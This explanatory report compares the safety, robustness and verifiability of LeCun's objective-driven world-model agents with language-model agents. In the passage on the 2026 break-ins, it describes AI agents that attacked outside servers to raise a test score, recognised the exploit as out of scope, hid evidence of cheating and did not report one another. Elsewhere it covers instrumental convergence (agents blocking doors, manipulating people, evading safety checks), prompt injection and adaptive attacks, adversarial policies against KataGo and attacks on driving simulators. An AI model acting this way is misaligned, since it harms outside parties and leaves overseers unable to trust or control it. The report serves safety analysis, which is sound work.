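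Designers can freeze the encoder, as Meta's team did, but then the robot cannot learn to represent anything new. If they instead retrain the guardrail after every update, it is no longer the fixed component that LeCun describes. One commenter on the critique suggested training other networks to translate the states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. The translations could be wrong too, but people could check them against camera images.

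### Planners look for favourable mistakes

A learned cost will also be wrong about some states that are unlike its training data. LeCun's 2022 paper mentions costs that would make an agent kind, such as one that falls when the agent perceives joy in people nearby, but it does not explain how to build them. Byrnes therefore imagines a version in which people rate video frames on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. This network might give its highest rating to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips who keep thanking the machine for the drug.

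The critic, which estimates future costs, has the same weakness when it judges a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Planning makes both kinds of error more dangerous. The planner selects the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it favors plans that the agent wrongly rates as fast and safe.

For example, suppose the robot makes this mistake about 1 in every 1,000 possible plans. If it chose a plan at random, it would pick a misjudged one 0.1% of the time. If it compares 800 independent plans, as many as V-JEPA 2-AC sampled in each round, the chance that at least one is misjudged is

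1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If misjudged plans look better than all the others, the robot will choose one of them more than half the time. A more thorough search increases the danger because it will find more of these plans.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured this effect in "World Models" (2018). They used a game based on Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. They trained a network on recordings of random play to predict the game, then trained a small policy entirely inside this learned model and tested it in the real game. The score is the average number of time steps the player survived.

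| Randomness of the model's predictions | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies that did best inside the model were no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. When the model had little randomness, the policy found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. More randomness made such flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the policy worse both in the model and in the real game.

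Ha and Schmidhuber optimised a policy in advance instead of planning during the game. A planner using the same model would tend to exploit the same flaws, since it also searches for whatever scores best in the model.

LeCun's slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, and mention planning for the worst case when several outcomes are possible. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that future AI systems should be able to estimate how reliable their predictions are. A planner could use these estimates to avoid plans whose outcomes it cannot predict reliably.

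But in the interview, LeCun uses uncertainty to explain curiosity. He says that an agent unsure what an action will do should take it, observe the result and correct its model, much as babies drop toys from a highchair to see them fall. A warehouse robot unsure whether a shadow is a person should not experiment, so the designers would have to specify when it may. Byrnes adds that the most obvious penalties for unfamiliar plans would cripple an agent's ability to learn and do research.

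### A correct cost can reward harmful means

Now suppose that the robot's world model is perfect and its guardrail recognises every person. People enter the aisle through a side door about five times a day, and the robot loses half a point each time it stops for one of them, or 2.5 points a day. If it pushed a crate against the door, it would lose 2 points once, for the time taken.

The robot will never consider the crate if it plans ten seconds ahead, but if it plans a whole day ahead, it will block the door, since the cost function scores that plan half a point better. The staff will then be unable to get in. The guardrail will not prevent this, because the plan also makes collisions less likely.

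Byrnes's main objection is a general form of this problem, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve it more reliably by gaining resources, staying switched on and keeping control of its situation. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible built-in costs. If low battery charge adds to the agent's cost and the agent predicts that people may not recharge it, its best plan may be to manipulate them or secure its own supply. Byrnes argues that removing these three costs would not be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

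He concludes that nobody knows what code to put in the cost module of a highly capable agent so that it stays under human control or cares about people. He accepts that a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kindness, but he thinks researchers should find it before developing the rest of the architecture.

In his slides, LeCun responds to such worries in general terms, saying that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that people will design the goals and guardrails. He says they will solve the remaining problems through trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments). He adds that societies already design objectives for people and for "superhuman entities" through lawmaking.

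The point about dominance does not answer Byrnes, because the robot that blocks the door has no desire to dominate anyone. The comparison with lawmaking is better, but laws are backed by safeguards that a fixed cost function lacks. Legislators amend laws when someone finds a loophole, judges interpret them, and most people would not kill even if the law allowed it.

Byrnes's critique is much stronger for general agents than for machines with few possible actions and a short planning horizon. If a robot that can only move crates blocked a door, its owners would soon notice and could change the cost function. This kind of trial and error is a weak safeguard for the agents that concern Byrnes, which could invent new technology or deceive their testers.

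*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. According to the reply, the result would not be provably safe, but neither is training language models on human feedback.

### Reading the plan before the robot acts

Ivan Vendrov, who has also analysed the safety of the 2022 design, is more optimistic about its explicit planning, which uses a world model that only makes predictions. If researchers can learn to read the model's hidden states, they can see what the agent intends to do and block any plan that leads to a catastrophe. In the warehouse, an inspector could see the crate against the door in the forecast before the robot moved it.

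This is an advantage over an agent that acts without forecasting, but Vendrov raises several caveats. A sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the safety checks and evade them. If engineers train all the modules together, the world model might learn to steer the agent's choices, and its forecasts would then no longer be pure predictions. People could change the agent's motives only through the configurator, which adjusts the cost for each task, and LeCun has hardly described it.

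Vendrov also expects most safety-relevant properties to come from how the modules interact, so nobody could predict them from the design alone. He compares the necessary work to making self-driving cars safe, with extensive testing and backup systems. By a rule of thumb from computer engineering, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as much work. The design would make the safety work easier to start, but that work would still be necessary.

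### What training does for language models

Language models are also trained on an objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the predicted rating of answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the model has moved from its original version π₀, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

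The reward model is a learned cost with the sign reversed, so it has the weakness Byrnes describes. Optimisation pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores too highly. The penalty limits this effect by keeping the answers close to those the original model would have given.

Training a model with human feedback works well on ordinary requests. In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

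Developers can also start from written principles. In "Constitutional AI" (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a short list of principles, then judge pairs of answers to provide the training signal. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human feedback, and less evasive when it refused.

Anyone can read and debate such principles, which is a clear advantage over a guardrail in latent space. But training only makes a model more likely to follow them. Unless developers add a separate filter, nothing checks each answer against the principles before the model gives it, so gaps in its training are a problem. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun says developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but there will always be a long tail of prompts it wasn't trained on.

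In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. That is hard to reconcile with his phrase "intrinsically unsafe", unless he meant that fine-tuning reduces the risk without removing it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, as The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports. Meta has also revealed an incident. According to DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an essay by a former OpenAI safety worker, neither Anthropic nor Meta had noticed its incident until OpenAI's became public.

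Three staff members from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to DT Next, OpenAI's agents had launched a series of cyberattacks to get a high score on a test.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents, which he considers "totally preventable". He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

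The former OpenAI worker disagrees, arguing in the essay that the agents understood their behaviour was unsanctioned and hid evidence of cheating, and that none of them reported the others to OpenAI. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a third explanation in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He thinks that laboratories train their models too hard on imperfect measures, such as benchmark scores and task completion rates, and that this encourages cheating. He quotes notes in which OpenAI's agents recognised that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

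These notes count against LeCun's reading. OpenAI had asked for a high score and had also limited the scope of the task. The notes do not prove that the agents understood anything in the human sense, but they show that the agents' reasoning included this limit and that the agents pursued the score regardless.

If LeCun is right that the agents did exactly what they were asked, his own design could fail in the same way. An objective-driven agent designed only to maximize its test score would also have attacked Hugging Face if it predicted that this would raise the score. The incidents also undermine his claim that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives, since these agents persistently pursued one.

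LeCun is right that better sandboxes could have prevented the break-ins. An objective-driven agent might also have avoided them if its designers had added a guardrail against connecting to outside computers and its world model had predicted the connection. But engineers can enforce the same rule with a firewall, which works on any agent, with or without a world model. In software, where a forbidden action is often easy to define, the objective-driven architecture adds less protection than it might in a warehouse.

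A readable plan improves safety only if a person or a program is ready to stop the agent. Vendrov hopes that people will inspect an agent's plans, but in these incidents the agents had written their reasons in plain English, and OpenAI still failed to respond adequately to three separate warnings, according to DT Next.

### Which failures would a perfect objective remove?

If the designers had a complete and correct statement of what people want, the warehouse robot would leave the side door clear, because the statement would count blocking it as a harm. An objective-driven agent would leave Hugging Face alone for the same reason. These failures happen because it is hard to state what people want, and any architecture that optimises an incomplete statement can produce them.

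The robot could still fail in other ways because it plans with learned parts. It could hit a person whom its encoder had left out, misread a latent state whose meaning had changed, or choose a plan because its world model mispredicted its outcome. A language-model agent, by contrast, could have the correct statement in its context and still not follow it, as the agents did with the scope of their test. LeCun's design does address this failure, since a planner with a hard limit cannot choose a plan that it predicts will exceed the limit.

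An explicit objective is most useful where people can define the harm in measurable terms and the world model is accurate, as with a robot that must keep its distance from people. It helps much less with a general assistant, whose harms are harder to define and whose plans may involve situations far outside its training data.

No general objective-driven agent exists yet, so no one can compare one with a language-model agent. In June 2026 LeCun said that AMI's planned applications were "not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

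## Which architectures hold up under attack and in unfamiliar conditions?

The warehouse robot's planner can reject a dangerous plan only if its camera, forecasts and cost function work as the engineers expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that its detector misses 1 person in 10,000 through ordinary error in the warehouse where it was trained. The owners then replace the white lamps with yellow ones, and the detector misses 1 person in 50 because the scene no longer resembles its training data. Later, someone finds a pattern that makes the detector fail and prints it on a jacket. Even under the old white lamps, the detector would miss the person in the jacket every time, while still missing only 1 in 10,000 of the other people.

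A test on typical crossings measures only how often a detector fails in ordinary conditions. Unfamiliar conditions change which cases come up, and an attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it. An attacker needs only one such weakness, so a more accurate detector may still be vulnerable even if it has fewer of them.

### How a one-centimetre error grows

Errors can build up over a rollout even when every step is quite accurate. Suppose the robot's world model predicts the position of a rolling trolley half a second at a time. Each step adds an error of up to ε = 1 cm and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. If all the errors point the same way, the total after H steps is

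ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

| Factor L | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

L depends on the situation as well as the model. If the trolley runs along a guide rail, the rail corrects small deviations, so L is below 1 and early errors shrink. If the trolley rolls past the corner of a rack, a difference of a centimetre can determine whether it clips the corner and swings round, so L is above 1. With the same one-step accuracy, a ten-second forecast can therefore be off by 5 cm or by almost 2 metres.

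Replanning after each observation limits the growth in forecast error. If the camera locates the trolley to within 0.5 cm before every step, the error in the next half-second forecast is at most 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.6 cm, however long the crossing lasts. But the planner still compares actions using five-second forecasts, which can be wrong by 29 cm. Replanning can correct a poor choice only if the robot can still leave the position its first action put it in before it is too late.

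Replanning also depends on accurate observations. If a dirty lens or an attacker shifts the trolley's apparent position by 30 cm, every new forecast starts with that error, and the next forecast can be wrong by 1 + 1.2 × 30 = 37 cm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn that small corruptions can compound during real execution as well as in the rollout. They add that a series of individually safe steps may not make a safe trajectory. For example, the robot could edge forward safely four times and end up between two racks with a trolley coming towards it.

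### Six places where an error can enter

Planning systems can fail in more ways than by making a wrong forecast. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, divides the operation of such a system into six stages. The warehouse examples and the last column are this report's additions.

| Stage | Possible error in the warehouse | Would a more accurate forecast from the same state prevent it? |
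|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | No recording shows a person behind a tall trolley | Only if engineers add such recordings |
| State and memory | The robot forgets someone who has walked behind a rack | No |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that a moving trolley will stay put | Yes |
| Evaluation and planning | The cost function rates a near miss as highly as a wide berth | No |
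| Action and control | The brakes respond 0.3 seconds late | Only if the model includes the delay |
| Feedback and update | The robot records a near miss as a success and learns from it | No |

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. One reason is that a description can contain everything needed to predict reward but omit a fact needed to choose the safe action. For example, a model trained to predict delivery times can leave out a person standing behind a rack if that person doesn't affect the delivery time.

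Using a world model to check another system's plans does not avoid this problem if both have the same blind spots. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 1 person in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If they share an encoder, both may miss the same person once in 100 cases, in which case the checker adds nothing. Liu and colleagues call the result a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong forecast makes a dangerous action look certified.

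### Convincing videos with the wrong physics

Some of a generative world model's errors are visible in its output. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had six models generate videos of driving or robot scenes. Other AI models scored the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic, although the researchers consider human judgement more reliable. The averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Scores were lowest for consistency over time, between 1.8 and 2.2. In one video a blue car emerged from the back of a truck, and in another, traffic lights floated in the air.

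*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated video with footage of real experiments. The footage covers 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A video model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five. A score of 100 means the generated video resembles the real recording as closely as a second take does. Many of the scenes are deliberately unusual, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, so a model cannot succeed just by reproducing common sequences.

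The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Another AI model, given pairs of videos and told to pick the generated one, identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of Sora's low score came from cuts between camera angles, which the benchmark penalises. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

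A video model can generate realistic frames and still predict events incorrectly. Given a burning match above a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 produced sharp, realistic frames in which a candle appeared at the water's surface and the match lit it. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because green tables are more common in its training data. If a robot planned with such a model, its forecast could replace an unusual obstacle with an ordinary one.

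The benchmark also had faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. After they corrected these faults and revised the scoring, six newer models scored between 25 and 35, and the model that had ranked first fell to third. Sora 2's results varied by more than the gap between any two models. With the original instructions, it scored 41 in a single run in October 2025 and 16 in April 2026, possibly because OpenAI had changed the service.

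Researchers have since raised the scores by using a latent world model to judge the generator's output. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) guided the video generator MAGI-1 with V-JEPA 2, Meta's latent predictor. On the original benchmark, MAGI-1's score rose from 56.3 to 62.6 when it received several seconds of video, and from 30.2 to 36.9 when it received a single image. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar 62.0 with video input. On the verified version, *SPAR* (2026) reached 44.5 with V-JEPA 2 as judge, compared with 40.6 for the MiniMax-H3 generator without such a judge. Odyssey-3's average of 63.4 is higher than both. The gains from adding a judge suggest that latent world models and video generators make different mistakes, so one can catch some of the other's.

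Video models can also add objects that are not in the scene, a fault that matters for planning and that higher physics scores would not fix. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) gave video models of robot arms instructions that the scene did not support, such as moving a white cup when no cup was there. The models generated a cup and showed the robot handling it. A planner that compares predicted outcomes with its goal would count this as a success.

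### Attacks on driving simulators

Generative models of traffic can fail worse when someone tampers with their inputs. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, with full access to the models' internals. The generated frames still looked normal, but a green light became red, and a car vanished partway through a scene. Volunteers with driving experience rated how badly each video had gone wrong, and an attack counted as successful if the average rating passed a threshold.

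| Model | Success of targeted attacks, human raters | Success of targeted attacks, GPT-5 as rater |
|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | 41% | 19% |
| DriveDreamer2 | 55% | 30% |

The more advanced generator was easier to attack. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because it follows its inputs more closely and keeps its scenes more consistent over time, so a corrupted input has a stronger and longer effect. GPT-5 missed many of the failures that people noticed, which is a reason for caution about automated scores like those in the 2025 study of driving and robot scenes.

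The team then added 800 attacked frames to an object detector's training data. The detector was about 4% less accurate than with the same amount of clean generated data. With attacked frames from DriveDreamer, it did slightly worse than with no generated data. According to the abstract, planning also became about 20% worse after training on attacked video. This figure apparently averages a 13.8% larger error in the planned path and a 26.7% higher collision rate.

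The average path error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. These collisions were hypothetical, because the researchers compared three-second plans with recorded drives and no car followed the plans. The paper describes the training on attacked video only for the object detector, so it is unclear how the planning result came about. The experiment shows that corrupted video can do some harm to other systems, but gives little idea of how often it would cause an accident.

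World models outside driving can also be attacked. *BadWorld* (2026) reports that barely visible changes to an input image made the rollouts of interactive world models collapse, drift away from the scene or stop following the user's controls. Liu and colleagues point out that one compromised generator can produce many faulty training examples, so the damage can outlast the attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, warns that planners trained on generated data can inherit its faults. A policy trained inside a world model, like Dreamer 4's, would inherit the world model's faults in the same way.

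### Noise that a latent predictor cannot ignore

A JEPA should have an advantage when a scene is full of unpredictable detail, since its encoder can leave that detail out. In "Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features" (2022), Vlad Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this with simple videos of a moving dot on a noisy background. The JEPAs tracked the dot at least as well as a model trained to reconstruct the image when the noise changed in every frame, but failed when each video had its own fixed noise pattern.

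An encoder can easily satisfy the training objective by describing only the fixed pattern. For example, the lens of the warehouse camera might collect a different pattern of dust each day. An encoder that describes the dust and ignores the people would pass a check for collapse, because its descriptions differ from day to day. Its next description would also be trivial to predict, because the dust doesn't move during the day. The experiment used a toy environment and earlier training methods, so it identifies a risk without showing how common it is in current models.

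Real robots add other difficulties, such as V-JEPA 2-AC's dependence on a hand-picked camera position. Compression alone does not protect a JEPA from attack. Its encoder is a neural network that takes images as input, and attackers have fooled many such networks with image changes that people barely notice.

### Robot policies in a rearranged room

Policies that map images directly to movements don't rely on predicted rollouts, which can be corrupted, but they also fail more often in unfamiliar scenes. In "LIBERO-Plus" (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues tested vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks, changing one aspect of the setup at a time. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

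Rewording the instructions made much less difference, but this does not show robustness, because the models often did not use the instructions at all. In the original tasks, the scene usually gave enough information to guess what to do. A robustness test therefore has to include changes that should alter the behaviour as well as changes that should not. For example, it should check whether the warehouse robot stops when the sign changes from "Go" to "Stop".

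More varied training helps, as it did for Physical Intelligence's household robots and the Manhattan networks, but engineers can only vary the conditions they think of.

### Hostile instructions in a web page

A language-model agent receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so if the page contains an instruction, the agent may follow it. Researchers call this prompt injection. "Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment" (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

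A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of repeated attempts than of current success rates.

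Defences often look better than they are because their developers test them against old attacks. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

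A world model might help an agent foresee that following an instruction on a page would send a private file to a stranger. But if the world model reads the same page, the hostile text can distort its predictions. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that derives its plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. Ordinary software around the language model then controls which data may go where, which guarantees protection against a defined class of attacks without predicting what the page will do. With this protection, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

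### A perfect model of Go was not enough

Go programs are a rare test of planning with a perfectly accurate world model. KataGo, one of the strongest, plays far better than any person. It uses the exact rules of the game to compute the position after each move it considers. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search compares possible continuations.

In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. KataGo consistently left a large, endangered ring of its own stones undefended until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, won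 14 of 15 games against another KataGo-based program.

More search helped KataGo, but the opponent still won 72% of the games when the program examined 10 million continuations before each move. KataGo's forecasts were correct because it applied the rules exactly. Its judgement of the resulting positions, the fourth of the six stages in the warehouse table, was wrong. Search could correct that judgement only if it went far enough ahead to reach the capture of the stones.

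Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" (2024): training KataGo on positions from the known attack, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and giving it a different network architecture. The first two worked against older attacks. But newly trained opponents still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three versions respectively, mostly with variations on the same strategy.

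This is strong evidence that a correct world model and a deep search do not make an agent robust to attack. KataGo became harder to beat as it searched more, so the evidence doesn't show that planning makes an agent less robust. A warehouse robot would have both an imperfect model of the aisle and an imperfect judgement of which situations are dangerous, and its planner would tend to choose plans that look better than they are because of those errors.

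### Why these results do not add up to a ranking

Attacks succeeded in 55% of cases against the driving simulator DriveDreamer2 and in more than 97% against the Go program KataGo, but these rates can't be used to compare the robustness of the two systems. Success meant a video that people rated as badly wrong for DriveDreamer2 and a lost game for KataGo. The attackers also differed in what they knew about the system, how much they could change and how many attempts they had.

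Rankings can change even between similar tasks. Baraldi and colleagues compared two robot policies, Octo and RT-1-X, in a simulator. On the standard tasks, Octo moved the correct object in 48% of trials and RT-1-X in 17%. With new instructions, such as putting a cube to the right of a plate, Octo's rate fell to 16% and RT-1-X's rose to 29%. This reversal is uncertain because RT-1-X completed only 3 of the 75 new tasks and Octo completed none.

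No study appears to have compared all these designs while changing only the architecture. Researchers could build a direct policy, a latent planner and a generative planner for the same simulated warehouse, using the same recordings, training budget and, wherever possible, encoder. They could add a language-model agent if the robots also had to read delivery labels, some of them containing hostile instructions.

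Each robot would face familiar crossings, then new lamps, new trolleys and a moved camera, and finally an attacker. The attacker should have the same number of attempts against each system and the same knowledge of it, and should tailor the attack to each one. Otherwise a design could look robust only because the attack suited its rivals better. The researchers should also try random disturbances of the same size as the attacks, to separate sensitivity to attack from sensitivity to any change.

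Chu and colleagues judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible, and the same standard suits this comparison. The researchers would count collisions, deliveries and unnecessary stops, because counting collisions alone would favor a robot that never moves. They could also replace the planner's learned forecasts with the simulator's own. If the collisions stopped, the learned forecasts would be the cause. If they continued, the cause would be the robot's perception, memory, goals or actions. KataGo, for example, still lost games despite having the exact rules.

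If one design hit people in 2% of encounters and another in 4%, such a study would need about 1,100 encounters with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five encounters a day, testing one design under one set of conditions in the real warehouse would take more than seven months, so most trials would have to be run in simulation. The researchers could then repeat the most revealing cases in a real aisle, with padded dummies in place of people.

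## How to assess an architecture for verifiability

An experiment like that would show how often each robot hits people in the trials. Before the warehouse owners let any of the robots into the aisle, they also have to judge how much a given piece of evidence tells them. There are four main kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, such as every path a person could take at up to 2 metres per second.
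- A statistical bound covers the conditions from which engineers drew a random sample. If 3,000 random encounters pass without a collision, the engineers can be 95% confident that the collision rate in such encounters is below 1 in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.
- A test covers only the cases that the engineers ran. Fifty hand-picked crossings may reveal a fault, but they don't support an estimate for all the others.
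- Inspection means that someone reads a forecast, an activation or a written explanation and judges whether it makes sense. It can reveal that something is wrong, but it rarely establishes that everything is right.

This order holds only if all four concern the same thing. The owners may learn less about their aisle from a proof about a simulator than from fifty real crossings.

### Proving what a neuron can do

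Suppose a single neuron sets the robot's speed, in metres per second, from two sensor readings x and y:

speed = ReLU(2x − y)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The engineers want to know whether the speed can exceed 1.2 when x lies in [0.4, 0.6] and y in [0.1, 0.3]. The lowest possible value of 2x − y is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither. These two calculations show that the speed stays within [0.5, 1.1], and so never exceeds 1.2, for any of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

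Passing ranges through the network this way becomes less precise as the network grows. Suppose a second neuron also computes ReLU(2x − y), and the network subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6, because the method does not track that both neurons received the same x and y. After many layers, the calculated range may be too wide to prove anything.

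An exact method has to examine two cases for each neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. If y could be as high as 1, for example, 2x − y could be as low as −0.2, and the verifier would have to examine both cases. Ten such neurons have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out most combinations in large groups, but "Reluplex" (Katz et al., 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

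Katz's team applied their method to ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had used a probabilistic model of two aircraft to work out the best advice, which they stored in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save space, they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs one of five recommendations.

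In 2017, checking a single property of one network could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The programs proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

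ACAS Xu has no separate world model in operation, only networks that recommend an action. Engineers could verify the networks because they are small and their five inputs are physical quantities that people can use to state requirements. But the proofs cover only the networks' advice. To show that two aircraft will not collide, engineers also need a model of how aircraft respond to that advice.

### The networks that verifiers can handle in 2026

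The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table gives its results for six kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Question for the verifier | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned drone dynamics with a controller | 275 | Does the controller keep the simulated drone stable? | 80 of 80 |
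| Neural safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Is the certificate valid in every state within set limits? | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice have the required property? | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can a slight change to an image change its label? | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Can a tiny camera movement change the label? | 99 of 100 |
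| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Can changes to one or more pixels change the label? | 18 of 18 |

Size is only one difficulty. The transformers, which belong to the same family of networks as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of the transformer problems. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set the problems had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers. The form of a network also matters, since one program in the competition rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

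The questions are also very narrow. For indoor object recognition, they cover camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The warehouse robot's camera probably shakes by more than that whenever its motor runs.

Even when a network is trained to be verifiable, verifiers often cannot prove that its correct answers would survive slight changes to the input. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers to be verifiable. The one with the best proven accuracy classified 84% of its test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the images that the answer was correct and would stay the same if the image changed slightly. For larger networks, two of the competing programs can fall back on sampling, which gives a statistical bound instead of a proof.

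Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but hardly any of those problems have a known counterexample that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems. The organisers want every program to eventually output a proof that separate software can check. Such checks matter more now that AI systems write verifiers. Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second, although the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

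The smallest network in the table is the closest to a world model. Researchers trained it to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions, then combined it with a controller. The proof shows that engineers can verify a learned predictor together with the controller that depends on it. But it applies to the learned dynamics, which may differ from a real drone's. The network is also very small, and even LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, has about 55,000 times as many parameters.

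Two sets of problems show how to state a requirement for a network that receives camera images. A distance is easy to write down in metres but not in pixels, so both sets put a learned image generator in front of the network. In one set, the generator turns an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway into an image, and the controller steers from that image. Engineers can then check the controller over a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. A verification result covers only the images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never draws snow.

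Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try every text. Proofs therefore need a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern.

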